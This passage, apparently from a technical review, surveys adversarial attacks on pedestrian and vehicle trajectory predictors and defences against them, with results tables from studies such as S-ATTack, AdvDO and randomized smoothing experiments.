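the distance between the forecast positions of neighbour j and person 1 at step t. With four neighbours and 12 steps, the matrix has 48 entries. The attack succeeds as soon as one of them falls below 0.2 metres. Nothing fixes in advance which entry that should be, and the choice strongly affects how large a perturbation the attacker needs. Saadatnejad and colleagues compare three losses, meaning three quantities that the search can try to minimise.

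The "no-attention" loss combines all the distances:

‖D(R)‖_F = √(Σ dⱼ,ₜ²)

This wastes most of the search effort on distant neighbours. The gradient of this quantity with respect to a distance is proportional to that distance, so a neighbour 10 metres away influences the search ten times as much as one 1 metre away, although the nearer neighbour is the better target.

The "hard-attention" loss looks only at the smallest entry in the matrix, the closest neighbour k at the closest step m:

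dₖ,ₘ + 0.1 ‖R‖_F

The added term keeps the perturbation small. However, a collision with the closest neighbour is not always the easiest to induce. A predictor may keep two friends half a metre apart however their past trajectories change, but predict a collision with a stranger who passes at 1 metre after only a small change.

The "soft-attention" loss leaves the choice of target to the search. It gives every entry a weight wⱼ,ₜ, with no negative weights and a sum of 1, and minimises over R and the weights W together:

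Σ wⱼ,ₜ tanh(dⱼ,ₜ) + 0.1 ‖R‖_F − 0.5 ‖W‖_F

The function tanh levels off for large values, so at equal weight a neighbour at 3 metres contributes a gradient about 1 percent as large as one at half a metre. The last term favours concentrating the weight on a few entries. With 48 entries, ‖W‖_F is 0.14 when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single entry has all the weight. The search starts from equal weights and ends with nearly all the weight on one neighbour at one time step.

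The attack otherwise uses projected gradient descent (PGD) with at most 100 iterations and stops at the first collision. The perturbation limit is slightly ambiguous because the formal definition lets each recorded position move by up to 0.2 metres, whereas the published algorithm clips each coordinate separately, which allows a diagonal shift of up to 0.28 metres.

### Results on six predictors

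Social-LSTM, Social-Attention, Social-GAN and D-Pool ran on Trajnet++ data, Social-STGCNN on its designers' version of ETH/UCY, and PECNet on the Stanford Drone Dataset (SDD).

| Predictor | Collision rate before | Collision rate under attack | Average change per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-LSTM | 7.8% | 89.8% | 3.1 cm |
| Social-Attention | 9.4% | 86.4% | 5.7 cm |
| Social-GAN | 13.9% | 85.0% | 3.4 cm |
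| D-Pool | 7.3% | 88.0% | 4.2 cm |
| Social-STGCNN | 16.3% | 59.1% | 11 cm |
| PECNet | 15.0% | 64.9% | 7.1 cm |

The four models tested on Trajnet++ failed about equally often under attack. Social-STGCNN and PECNet were more robust and needed larger perturbations to make them fail, but they were tested on different data, so their design may not be the reason.

The perturbations may be less gentle than the averages in the last column suggest. An average of 4.2 centimetres over nine positions could come from changes of 19 centimetres in each of the last two positions and none in the others. Saadatnejad and colleagues found that S-ATTack tends to make its largest changes in the last few positions.

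They compared the three losses on D-Pool, along with random noise:

| Change to the recorded past | Collision rate | Average change per position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 0 |
| Random noise | 17.6% | 19.9 cm |
| No-attention loss | 44.7% | 17.9 cm |
| Hard-attention loss | 84.8% | 4.1 cm |
| Soft-attention loss | 88.0% | 4.2 cm |

Random noise nearly five times as large as the attack's average change caused a fifth as many collisions, so the direction of the changes matters far more than their size. Nearly all of the gain over the no-attention loss comes from aiming at one neighbour at one moment. Letting the search pick that target adds only 3 percentage points, though it can greatly reduce the change needed in single scenes. In one scene, the soft-attention loss caused a collision with an average change of 1.4 centimetres and the hard-attention loss with 4 centimetres, while the no-attention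 loss reached 15.5 centimetres without causing one.

### Perturbations that transfer between models

Saadatnejad and colleagues also tested the perturbations they had made for one predictor on the others. Each row in this table is the predictor they made the perturbations for, and each column is the predictor they tested.

| Perturbations made for | Social-LSTM | Social-Attention | Social-GAN | D-Pool | Social Force |
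|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-LSTM | 89.8% | 53.0% | 40.8% | 88.4% | 0.69% |
| Social-Attention | 82.7% | 86.4% | 59.7% | 81.3% | 0.70% |
| Social-GAN | 85.1% | 57.8% | 85.0% | 55.6% | 1.30% |
| D-Pool | 68.3% | 70.0% | 84.1% | 88.0% | 0.60% |

Perturbations made for Social-LSTM caused collisions in D-Pool as often as those made for D-Pool itself. Even the lowest transfer rate between neural networks, 40.8 percent, was more than twice the rate that much larger random noise achieved on D-Pool. Saadatnejad and colleagues suggest that perturbations transfer because none of these networks has a built-in rule against collisions and because the training data are too few to cover all the inputs a predictor may receive. Another cause could be that the networks all extrapolate from the latest positions, so a change that bends one forecast to the left would bend the others the same way.

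The Social Force model, whose equations make people repel each other, forecast no collisions before the attack and had a collision rate of at most 1.3 percent after it. Saadatnejad and colleagues didn't run the search on the Social Force model itself, so the result shows that perturbations made for neural networks don't carry over to it, but not that it would withstand an attack designed for it. The repulsion rule also makes the model's forecasts less accurate.

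### Smoothing and retraining as defences

S-ATTack does not require the altered past to be smooth, so an obvious defence is to smooth it. Saadatnejad and colleagues fitted a fourth-order polynomial to each altered past and gave D-Pool the smoothed version. This lowered the collision rate under attack from 88.0 to 61.6 percent. When they also smoothed the perturbation after every round of the search, so that the attack took the filter into account, the rate rose to 72.0 percent.

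The constant-velocity rule helps to explain why the filter does so little. A fourth-order polynomial has five coefficients, so it can follow nine positions closely, especially at the ends, and it keeps 96 percent of a change made to the last position alone. Without a filter, errors of +3 and −3 centimetres in the last two positions shift the end of the constant-velocity forecast by 0.75 metres. Smoothing reduces this to 0.47 metres. But an attacker who knows the filter can spread 3-centimetre errors over all nine positions, with signs chosen to suit the polynomial, and shift the end by 0.96 metres, more than without the filter. The informed attack on D-Pool searched only among smooth perturbations, so 72.0 percent may understate what an attacker could do.

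Retraining worked better. Saadatnejad and colleagues continued training D-Pool on a mix of the original data and past trajectories perturbed by S-ATTack, with the perturbations limited to 3 centimetres instead of 20.

| D-Pool | ADE / FDE in metres | Collision rate before | Collision rate under a 3 cm attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.57 / 1.23 | 7.3% | 37.3% |
| Retrained with random noise | 0.57 / 1.23 | 7.5% | 36.1% |
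| Retrained with S-ATTack | 0.60 / 1.28 | 6.5% | 14.7% |

Training on random noise barely helped, so the benefit came from training on worst cases. The retrained model also forecast slightly fewer collisions on unaltered data. For larger perturbations, the only evidence is one scene in which the retrained model avoided a collision. The test used the same attack as the training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues warn that models that looked robust after such defences have later failed against stronger attacks, and give this as a reason to seek proofs of robustness.

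### What a predicted collision proves

Real people sometimes walk less than 0.2 metres apart, which S-ATTack would count as a collision. Korbmacher, Dang and Tordeux (2023), in *Predicting pedestrian trajectories at different densities*, applied the same threshold to recorded paths and found "collisions" in the ZARA2 scene. When they replayed these paths, they saw people walking in groups. At a threshold of 0.4 metres, such "collisions" appeared in the recorded paths of most ETH/UCY scenes.

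Real pedestrians rarely come within 0.2 metres of each other, but predictors forecast this far more often, even without an attack. Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023) found in *Joint Metrics Matter* that 0.5 percent of people in the ETH/UCY recordings come this close to someone else, compared with 6.3 percent in forecasts by AgentFormer and 11.3 percent in forecasts by Trajectron++. In UNIV, the most crowded scene, the figures were 2.1 percent in the recordings and 28.1 percent in Trajectron++'s forecasts.

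Weng and colleagues trace this to best-of-20 scoring, which picks the best forecast for each person separately. A model can score well if its third forecast is right for Anna and its eleventh is right for Ben, even if Anna and Ben walk into each other in all 20. When the score must use the same forecast for everyone in the scene, MemoNet's average error on ETH/UCY rises from 0.22 to 0.43 metres. Weng and colleagues added this joint score to AgentFormer's training, and its collision rate fell from 6.3 to 5.4 percent. Colliding forecasts therefore partly result from how researchers train models. If a model is only meant to forecast each person separately, two paths that meet don't contradict each other. When two people approach head-on, the most probable path for each is roughly straight, though both will in fact step aside a little.

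Collision rates also depend on the version of the dataset and on how a study counts collisions. PECNet forecast collisions in 15.0 percent of the cases on SDD before the attack in the S-ATTack study, but in practically none on the version of SDD that Weng and colleagues used, which has 1.5 people per sequence on average. Weng and colleagues also count contact between two time steps, which S-ATTack's criterion does not include. Two people walking straight at each other, each at 1.25 metres per second, get 1 metre closer in every step, so they can pass through each other without being less than 0.2 metres apart at any step. At that speed, this happens in about 60 percent of dead-centre collisions.

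A distance threshold also does not distinguish a brush of shoulders from a head-on crash. Korbmacher and colleagues instead propose time to collision, which is how long two people would take to touch if both kept their current velocity. If contact means a distance of 0.4 metres, two people who are 4 metres apart and approach each other at normal walking pace have a time to collision of 1.4 seconds, while two people walking side by side half a metre apart would never collide. When Korbmacher and colleagues penalised short times to collision while training Social-LSTM, the model's collisions on low-density data halved with no loss of accuracy. Saadatnejad and colleagues also recommend further study of this measure.

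A model that forecasts no collisions can still be inaccurate. ORCA, a hand-written model that chooses each person's velocity to avoid everyone else, never forecast a collision in the tests by Korbmacher and colleagues. But its 4.8-second forecasts had very large errors in dense crowds, because its simulated people tend to freeze when no free path is left.

The S-ATTack experiments also lack a comparison that would show how the collisions relate to social understanding. All six networks receive the neighbours' positions, and Saadatnejad and colleagues didn't attack a predictor that ignores neighbours, such as the constant-velocity rule. With a limit of 0.2 metres per coordinate, an attacker can move the end of that rule's forecast by 5 metres along each axis, which is enough to reach the path of almost anyone nearby. The rule would very likely fail as often as the networks, even though it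 has no social understanding. A high collision rate under attack is therefore good evidence that small changes can steer a forecast and that nothing in the model prevents the resulting collisions, but poor evidence of how much the model has learned about how people react to each other.

### Whether predictors use neighbours at all

Saadatnejad and colleagues found that their attack search failed once it treated the neighbours' forecasts as fixed, and they conclude from this that the models have a limited social understanding. The test covers only one scene. In another scene, the forecasts of Social-Attention and D-Pool shifted away from the collision, but not far enough to avoid it, and those of Social-LSTM did not change at all.

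The researchers also tested the models without attacking them. They simulated two pedestrians walking towards each other who would meet at a given future step, and repeated this 1,000 times for each step with a little random noise. Social-LSTM and D-Pool both forecast many collisions. Both did worse at some middle steps than at earlier ones, even though a later meeting point gives the model more time to avoid a collision. In the example shown, the Social Force model slowed one pedestrian down and avoided the collision.

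*You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion by a different method, using Shapley values to measure how much each input contributes to a predictor's accuracy. In game theory, Shapley values divide a payout among players. Here the players are the person's own past trajectory and each neighbour, and the payout is the reduction in forecast error. A neighbour's value is the difference in error with and without that neighbour, averaged over all combinations of the other inputs. The researchers remove a neighbour by cutting the connection in the network, and replace the person's own past with that of someone standing still. For each scene, they keep only the most influential neighbour.

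On ETH/UCY, SDD and the driving dataset nuScenes, even that neighbour contributed almost nothing. A random person copied in from elsewhere contributed about as much as a real neighbour. The person's own past did nearly all the work. Removing every neighbour at once gave the same picture:

| Predictor | Data | ADE with neighbours | ADE without neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-STGCNN | ETH/UCY (metres) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
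| Trajectron++ | ETH/UCY (metres) | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| PECNet | SDD (pixels) | 9.29 | 9.28 |
| Trajectron++ | Basketball | 4.86 | 6.62 |
| PECNet | Basketball | 7.95 | 9.78 |

The basketball rows come from tracking data of professional games, where players constantly react to each other, and on this data the same models do use neighbours. The networks can evidently learn interactions, but training on the usual pedestrian datasets does little to encourage this. *Who Walks With You Matters* (2024) splits a newer model's forecasts into contributions from the person's own past, their group and everyone else. Consistent with this pattern, the share from everyone else was largest on basketball data.

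These results don't contradict the frozen-neighbour test, because a forecast can respond to a neighbour without becoming more accurate. Makansi and colleagues averaged accuracy over whole datasets, in which close encounters are rare, whereas S-ATTack creates such encounters. Placing an artificial neighbour about half a metre from the target also clearly changed the forecasts of the newer model *SocialCircle+* (2024), though not all 20 to the same degree. Makansi and colleagues caution that a value near zero doesn't mean that neighbours have no influence on real people, since a model may have failed to learn that influence.

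*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (Rahimi, Luan et al., 2023) simulated crowds of 8 to 18 people with ORCA, then removed one neighbour and ran each scene again. The neighbour's true effect on a person is the distance between that person's paths in the two runs. The study then removed the same neighbour from a predictor's input and compared the change in its forecast with the true effect. Six predictors, with an ADE of 0.24 to 0.33, misjudged the effect by only 0.02 to 0.05 for neighbours who made no difference, but by 0.33 to 0.72 for neighbours who mattered. A closer examination of AutoBot showed that it usually underestimated the effect, most of all when the influence was indirect, as when an elderly person makes someone else swerve and that second person gets in the way of the person whose path is being forecast.

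Modelling neighbours does not necessarily improve predictions in denser crowds. Korbmacher and colleagues compared Social-LSTM with a plain LSTM that ignores neighbours. Social-LSTM was slightly more accurate on ETH/UCY, but the plain LSTM had lower errors and fewer collisions in laboratory corridors with two to three people per square metre.

These studies, together with the sensitivity to the last observed position, suggest why S-ATTack works. On the usual data, a forecast depends mostly on the person's own latest movement. When the attack distorts the extrapolation of that movement, the neighbours' tracks correct it weakly or not at all. An attacker who can change only a neighbour's track should therefore have less influence over the forecast than one who can change the person's own track. This prediction is a conjecture, because an input that has little effect on average can still have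 a large effect under the worst perturbation.

### Attacks on accuracy and attacks towards a chosen path

Few later attacks focus on pedestrians. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, lists about ten methods under trajectory prediction and planning, most of them from driving. In 2023, Zhang, Xu and colleagues wrote that little work existed on the robustness of trajectory predictors.

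The newest attack results on pedestrian data come from the tests of *TrajRS* in June 2026. Zhang, Jin and colleagues used PGD to increase the displacement error of Trajectron++, AgentFormer, MID and MemoNet on ETH/UCY. A scene counted as safe if the best-of-20 ADE stayed within 2 metres. This threshold is generous because the unattacked errors were 0.21 to 0.29 metres and PGD has to push all 20 forecasts beyond 2 metres. The share of scenes that survive PGD is an upper bound on the share that is truly safe, because a stronger attack might break more. For most perturbation sizes, this upper bound for the original models was lower than the share of scenes that the researchers could prove safe for smoothed versions. The results are curves of the share of safe scenes against perturbation size in the L2 norm, so they aren't directly comparable with S-ATTack's collision rates.

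An attack that maximises displacement error needs the ground truth but no neighbours, so it also works on a person walking alone. However, it can miss dangerous failures, since a forecast that crosses someone's path may have an error of only 0.5 metres.

The effect of a predictor's design on its robustness to such attacks is clearer for vehicles than for pedestrians. In *STEP*, attacks that could move recorded vehicle positions by up to 1 metre raised the error of the predictor ADAPT by about 34 percent, and the errors of AutoBot and Wayformer six- to sevenfold. AutoBot and Wayformer lost less accuracy when trained on a larger and more varied dataset. If the same holds for pedestrians, the small size of ETH/UCY contributes to the predictors' vulnerability, as Saadatnejad and colleagues suspected.

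An attacker may also want one particular wrong forecast. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors* (Tan, Wang and Kantaros, 2022) introduced the first attack of this kind, which isn't specific to pedestrians. The attacker chooses a target path, and the search alters the past trajectory to bring the forecast as close to that path as possible. Constraints keep the altered trajectory close to the original and away from obstacles, so that it looks natural and someone could safely follow it.

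For a pedestrian at the kerb, the obvious target is a forecast that they stay there. This is harder than causing an arbitrary error, and *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* notes that targeted attacks often have a narrower range of possible outcomes. For example, someone who walks at 1.25 metres per second covers 0.5 metres per step. To make the constant-velocity rule forecast that they stand still, an attacker has to move the last position back and the one before it forward by 25 centimetres each. Within S-ATTack's limit of 20 centimetres, the attacker can at most make the rule forecast that the person slows to 0.25 metres per second, which still puts them 1 metre into the road.

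## Attacks and defences limited to motion that is physically possible

An attacker who tries to mislead a predictor through their movement must be physically able to make that movement, and a limit on displacement alone doesn't ensure this. Researchers have studied limits on motion mainly for cars. A few equations describe a car's motion well, and software can steer a car along a computed path.

### How small shifts turn into large accelerations

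Whether a shifted path is physically possible depends on the size of the shift and the time Δt between recorded positions. If an attack moves successive positions by a distance d in alternating directions, the extra acceleration is 4d / Δt².

| Time step | Example | d = 3 cm | d = 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | L-GAP, left turns in a driving simulator | 12 m/s² | 80 m/s² |
| 0.4 s | ETH/UCY, pedestrians | 0.75 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
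| 0.5 s | nuScenes, city driving | 0.5 m/s² | 3.2 m/s² |

A top sports car can accelerate at about 10 m/s², according to *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022). At ten positions per second, even a 3-centimetre zigzag would exceed that limit, while at two positions per second, a 20-centimetre zigzag would stay within it. How unrealistic an attack looks therefore depends partly on how often the dataset records positions.

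Some attacks don't correspond to any motion. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* changed each of a driving model's 97 input numbers by up to 0.05, whether the number was a speed, an angle or the code for a type of object. This moved the end of the forecast for the test car's own path by up to about 8 metres. No driver could cause that input, so the result is some evidence of the network's sensitivity but little evidence of what happens on a road.

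### Limits taken from recorded driving

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) were the first to attack vehicle trajectory predictors using only physically possible motion, in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their attacker drives near a self-driving car along a path that makes its predictor forecast, for example, a lane change that never happens.

The attack keeps the altered path natural by limiting five quantities: speed, acceleration along and across the direction of travel, and the rate at which each acceleration changes. Each must stay within three standard deviations of its mean in the dataset. No position may move by more than 1 metre, because a car 1.7 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane can shift that far without leaving it. When a PGD step breaks a limit, the algorithm multiplies the whole perturbation by the largest factor below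 1 that satisfies every limit.

The researchers tested three predictors on three driving datasets, with 100 scenes from each. On average the attack raised the ADE by 167 percent and the FDE by 150 percent. In 62 percent of the attacks, the forecast was off by more than half a lane width on average. On Apolloscape, a dataset of city traffic, the ADE still rose by 86 percent when the attack could move each position by at most 20 centimetres.

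When the researchers deleted half or all of the other vehicles from the input, the error under attack stayed about the same. This matches the finding on pedestrian data that a forecast depends mostly on the person's own latest movement. *FQA*, a predictor that relies mainly on the last two positions, was less accurate than Trajectron++ on normal paths but more accurate under attack on two of the three datasets. Zhang, Hu and colleagues attribute this to the attacker having fewer useful positions to change. Extrapolating from two positions is fragile, as the constant-velocity example showed, but a network that uses many more features can be even more fragile.

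### Changing the controls instead of the positions

Cao, Xiao and colleagues found that 9 to 14 percent of the paths this attack produced on nuScenes turned more tightly than a real car can. One reason may be that sideways acceleration equals speed squared times curvature, so a limit on it hardly restricts how tightly a slow car can turn. The nuScenes limit of 0.94 m/s² would let a car moving at 1 metre per second turn with a radius of about 1 metre, whereas a real car needs roughly 5 metres.

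Their own attack, AdvDO, never changes positions directly. It uses the kinematic bicycle model, which describes a car by its position (x, y), heading θ and speed v, and moves it with two controls, acceleration a and curvature κ:

v(t+1) = v(t) + a(t)Δt

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + v(t)κ(t)Δt

x(t+1) = x(t) + v(t) cos θ(t) Δt

y(t+1) = y(t) + v(t) sin θ(t) Δt

The attack first finds controls that reproduce the recorded path. Since nuScenes has only two positions per second, this step also fills in positions between them. PGD then changes the controls, and the equations of motion turn them back into a path for the predictor. These equations are differentiable, so the gradient of the forecast error passes through them to the controls. Extra terms in the objective penalise paths that come close to other vehicles, stray more than 1 metre from the original or exceed a car's physical limits.

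The table gives the ADE in metres on 150 nuScenes scenes, for predictors that also receive a map.

| Attack | AgentFormer | Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 1.88 |
| Zhang, Hu and colleagues, original limits | 2.34 | 2.53 |
| Zhang, Hu and colleagues, corrected limits | 1.88 | 1.93 |
| AdvDO, present state fixed | 2.23 | 2.48 |
| AdvDO, starting state fixed | 3.39 | 3.20 |

With corrected limits, the older attack barely worked. This probably reflects a weak search rather than safe predictors, because AdvDO caused much larger errors within the limits. The older attack shrinks the whole perturbation whenever one position breaks a limit, which leaves most of the allowed perturbation unused. AdvDO changes the controls instead, so the motion stays feasible by construction.

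AdvDO has two versions. The first fixes the car's state at the start of the recorded past, so the car can reach the present with a different position, speed and heading. The second fixes the car's present state, so the car ends up where it really was and could still follow the recorded future. The second version raised AgentFormer's error by 0.40 metres, compared with 1.56 for the first, and Trajectron++'s by 0.60 metres, compared with 1.32. Much of the larger increase may therefore come from the car really moving differently, which makes the recorded future a poor reference for measuring error.

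Cao, Xiao and colleagues also showed 50 altered paths to five people with driving licences, who on average judged that 2.2 of the paths broke traffic rules. The test was small, but few attack studies include any human evaluation.

Other attacks define the limits differently. *SA-Attack* (2024) combines limits on curvature with the trend of the car's future path so that the altered path stays smooth at different speeds. *EL-Attack* (2025) searches partly in the internal representation of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, so that the paths resemble real traffic. Learned limits need no equations of motion, but they depend on the training data. Cao, Xiao and colleagues point out that driving datasets contain almost only safe scenes, and they show an example in which a generative method produced a car driving on the wrong side of the road.

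### Keeping the recorded future within reach

*Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) changes the past and the future together, to avoid altered pasts from which a car could no longer follow its recorded future. Like AdvDO, the attack changes acceleration and curvature. At each step, it may change acceleration by at most 2 m/s² and curvature by at most 0.05 per metre. The altered future must continue from the altered past under the same limits on the controls and deviate sideways from the recorded path by no more than 0.9 metres.

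The objective includes the penalty −ln(0.9 − distance), which grows without bound as the path nears the 0.9-metre limit. If a step would still cross the limit, the algorithm halves the step until it doesn't.

The experiment used 1,024 left turns from L-GAP, made by 16 people in a driving simulator while a self-driving car approached from the opposite direction. Trajectron++ used 1.2 seconds of the turning car's past motion to predict the next 1.2 seconds.

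| What the attack changes | ADE | Largest shift of a past position | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 m | – | 0.5 m/s² |
| Positions | 4.05 m | 0.77 m | 53 m/s² |
| Positions, with the limits of Zhang, Hu and colleagues | 3.07 m | 0.71 m | 49 m/s² |
| Controls | 1.03 m | 0.84 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Controls, with a reachable future | 0.25 m | 0.15 m | 0.9 m/s² |

Attacks on positions require, on average, about five times the acceleration of gravity, sustained over the whole past. Limits taken from recorded driving hardly help, partly because L-GAP includes collisions with extreme accelerations, which loosen the limits. Changing the controls instead reduces the error to a quarter, and requiring a reachable future reduces it to a sixteenth.

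Under the same limits, an attack aimed at the final position instead of the average produced an average error of 0.58 metres, so 0.25 metres isn't the worst that a feasible attack can do. The attack meant to maximise the average error had found a poor solution, and moved the past trajectory by only 15 of the 90 centimetres allowed. The gap between 4.05 and 0.25 metres therefore overstates the effect of the motion limits alone.

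Later results confirm that feasible attacks can still greatly increase prediction error. In 2026, Schumann and colleagues applied the same method to *rounD*, a dataset of real traffic at German roundabouts. With no position moved more than 0.25 metres, the ADE of Trajectron++ rose from 0.12 to 4.99 metres, while that of ADAPT, another vehicle predictor, rose only from 0.54 to 0.66 metres. On L-GAP, the attack affected ADAPT more, raising its error by 0.70 metres, compared with 0.19 metres for Trajectron++. The effect of a feasible attack therefore depends heavily on the combination of predictor and dataset, and a single test is weak evidence about either one.

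The 2025 study also introduced an attack that hides a collision instead of faking one. It combines a future path that hits the self-driving car with a past path that keeps the forecast close to the one made without an attack. In 72 percent of scenes the altered path led to a collision, while fewer than 2 percent of the forecasts included one. The past path shifted by at most 7 centimetres on average, and the forecast error was the same as without an attack.

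This may be a limit of prediction more than a flaw in the predictor. If a driver behaves normally until the last moment and then swerves, the driver's earlier motion contains almost no trace of the swerve, and no predictor could find one. A good predictor could still assign some probability to the swerve.

### Attacks that see only success or failure

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tried particle swarm optimisation, a black-box attack that moves a group of candidate perturbations towards the best ones found so far. It did about as well as PGD on Apolloscape. A short observed trajectory has few coordinates and the limits on perturbing it are tight, so the search space is small.

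The decision-based *DTP-Attack* works with even less information. In the tests on vehicles, an attempt succeeded if it pushed the forecast at least 2 metres sideways or 3 metres lengthwise on average. The search runs backwards compared with PGD:

1. Sample random altered paths until one succeeds. It may be far from the original.
2. Take a random step at right angles to the line between the altered and the original path, which keeps the distance roughly the same. If the attempt fails, try a smaller step.
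3. Take a step towards the original path, again shrinking it if the attempt fails.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no step towards the original succeeds.

In one example, the mean squared difference from the original path fell from 9.48 to 1.20 within 24 queries, and to 0.29 after about 2,000.

*DTP-Attack* applies no motion limits in its search, arguing that a path close to the original is feasible without them. The L-GAP results contradict this for data with ten positions per second, where shifts averaging 20 centimetres required impossible accelerations. The argument is more plausible at the two positions per second that *DTP-Attack* used. It also counted an attack as successful only if the path passed a check against the vehicle model from *SA-Attack*, so its success rates of 41 to 81 percent exclude paths that failed this check. It gives no feasibility figure for the reported increases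 in ADE, by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2, and its method does not ensure that the recorded future stays reachable.

The lowest success rate, 41 percent, was against a version of Trajectron++ that also receives a map, which gives the network information that the attacking driver can't alter by driving. Without the map, the rate on the same dataset was 78 percent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues likewise found that the map reduced the error of Trajectron++ by 22 percent on normal paths and 31 percent on attacked ones.

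But attackers can also target the map. *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map Based Attacks* (2023) studies such attacks because driving an adversarial path close to another vehicle is dangerous and may not appeal to attackers. Most predictors tested on ETH/UCY take only positions as input, so they are immune to map attacks but also lack the protection a map provides.

### Attacks that last

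A self-driving car makes a new forecast several times a second, so one wrong forecast may do no harm. A lasting attack is harder because each recorded position belongs to several overlapping histories, and the same changes have to work for all of them. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues attacked every forecast over 3 seconds on Apolloscape, ADE rose by 142 percent, compared with 239 percent when they attacked a single forecast. The average sideways error fell from 2.49 to 0.95 metres, about half the deviation needed to suggest a lane change.

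Cao, Xiao and colleagues let a simulated car plan its route from the attacked forecasts. Using a planner that follows the lane centre, the car collided in 26 of 150 scenes when it made one 6-second plan and kept to it, and in 12 when it replanned every half second under a continuous attack.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, doubt that an attacker could drive a computed path precisely enough, so their adversarial car stays parked at the roadside. Three small cardboard discs near it distort the laser returns, and the self-driving car's detector reports the parked car at slightly wrong positions and angles. The predictor then forecasts that the parked car will pull out.

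The attack first uses PGD to compute which errors in the newest reported position would do the most damage, for each of five overlapping past trajectories in turn. A swarm search then looks for places where the discs would cause roughly those errors. Yu and colleagues based the limit on the errors on the detector's behaviour, not on what a car can physically do. They simulated 1,000 random placements of the discs and kept the errors within three standard deviations of what these produced.

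They tested the attack on 50 nuScenes scenes and counted a collision when the outlines of the two cars overlapped at any future step. The collision rate averaged 53 percent over four successive forecasts, compared with 26 percent for an earlier attack that aims at a single moment. The new attack also tolerated inaccuracy better. It tries to bring the parked car's forecast path close to the self-driving car's planned path. When the self-driving car passed 10 centimetres from the expected point, the distance between the two paths grew from 6.4 to 6.7 metres, compared with 7.2 to 10.3 metres for the earlier attack. Against a predictor that the attacker had not used to compute the placements, the new attack lost its advantage in collisions (26 against 28 percent).

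### Training on feasible attacks

The attacks used in adversarial training limit how well it works. Cao, Xiao and colleagues trained AgentFormer on two kinds of altered vehicle paths and tested each version against both attacks. The errors are ADE in metres, and the last column is the share of unattacked forecasts that miss the recorded path by too much.

| Trained on | Error under AdvDO | Error under the attack of Zhang, Hu and colleagues | Misses without attack |
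|---|---|---|---|
| Normal data | 3.39 | 2.34 | 28.2% |
| AdvDO paths | 2.54 | 2.42 | 35.1% |
| Paths from Zhang, Hu and colleagues' attack | 2.81 | 2.72 | 37.8% |

Training on AdvDO paths removed about half of the damage that AdvDO causes but didn't help against the other attack. Training on the less realistic paths made AgentFormer worse even against the attack that had produced them, probably because the network used capacity to learn motion that never occurs. Both kinds of training reduced accuracy on normal data.

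Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, reduced this loss of accuracy by adding varied driving data designed for the task. Compared with a predictor trained on normal data, their vehicle predictor did 46 percent better under attack and only 3 percent worse on normal data. A planner using its forecasts also had fewer collisions and drove off the road less.

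Zhang, Hu and colleagues avoided adversarial training because it is slow and tends to protect only against the kind of attack used in training. They instead added random perturbations that obey their motion limits to half of the training paths, and the error of Trajectron++ under attack fell by 24 percent. Random noise barely improved the robustness of the pedestrian predictor D-Pool. The perturbations in the vehicle experiment were much larger, up to a metre instead of 3 centimetres, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell whether this explains the contrast.

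### Detecting and filtering altered paths

Physically feasible attacks on vehicle trajectories can still be detected because the altered car keeps speeding up and slowing down. Zhang, Hu and colleagues flagged a path as adversarial if the variation in its acceleration over time exceeded a threshold. This simple rule outperformed a trained classifier, catching 88 percent of the adversarial paths but also flagging 27 percent of the normal ones.

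A false-alarm rate of 27 percent is too high for most purposes. If one car in a thousand were attacking, only about one alarm in 300 would be real. The researchers therefore used the alarm only to switch on a filter, rather than to stop the car. The filter replaces each position with the average of itself and its two neighbours.

| Defence | Error under attack | Error without attack |
|---|---|---|
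| Filter on every path, test only | −13% | +28% |
| Filter on flagged paths, test only | −12% | +6% |
| Filter and random perturbations in training | −26% | +11% |

The attacker in these tests knew the defence and computed the attack with it in place, so the reductions don't depend on a naive attacker, but they are small. In one scene the defence failed completely because the altered path was already smooth, and the self-driving car detected a real lane change 2.5 seconds late.

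An attack that alters the control inputs should be harder to detect. In the L-GAP experiment, the average acceleration was 0.9 m/s² for the attack that kept the future path physically reachable and 0.5 m/s² for unaltered driving. Almost any filter would detect an average of 53 m/s². Schumann and colleagues mention one later detector for adversarial vehicle paths, by Fan and co-workers, and consider systematic defences largely unexplored.

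### Smoothing positions or controls

Schumann and colleagues tested randomized smoothing as a practical defence for vehicle predictors, without proving its robustness. Their smoothed predictor averages the forecasts from 20 noisy copies of the recorded past. They added the noise either directly to the positions or to the acceleration and other controls. The equations of motion turn control noise into a smooth deviation that a car could have driven. The researchers scaled the control noise so that both kinds end up displacing the path by about the same amount.

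They also compared smoothing only at test time with smoothing at test time and training the predictor on noisy paths. The table shows the ADE in metres under the feasible attacks from 2025 with a reachable future, at a noise level of 0.25 metres.

| Data and predictor | Smoothing | No attack | 0.25 m attack | 1 m attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rounD, Trajectron++ | none | 0.12 | 4.99 | 6.34 |
| | positions, test only | 0.34 | 1.41 | 2.71 |
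| | controls, test only | 0.53 | 2.82 | 4.88 |
| | controls, training and test | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.10 |
| rounD, ADAPT | none | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| | positions, test only | 1.50 | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| | controls, test only | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| L-GAP, Trajectron++ | none | 0.47 | 0.66 | 2.06 |
| | positions, test only | 0.47 | 0.64 | 2.02 |
| | controls, test only | 0.64 | 0.75 | 2.56 |
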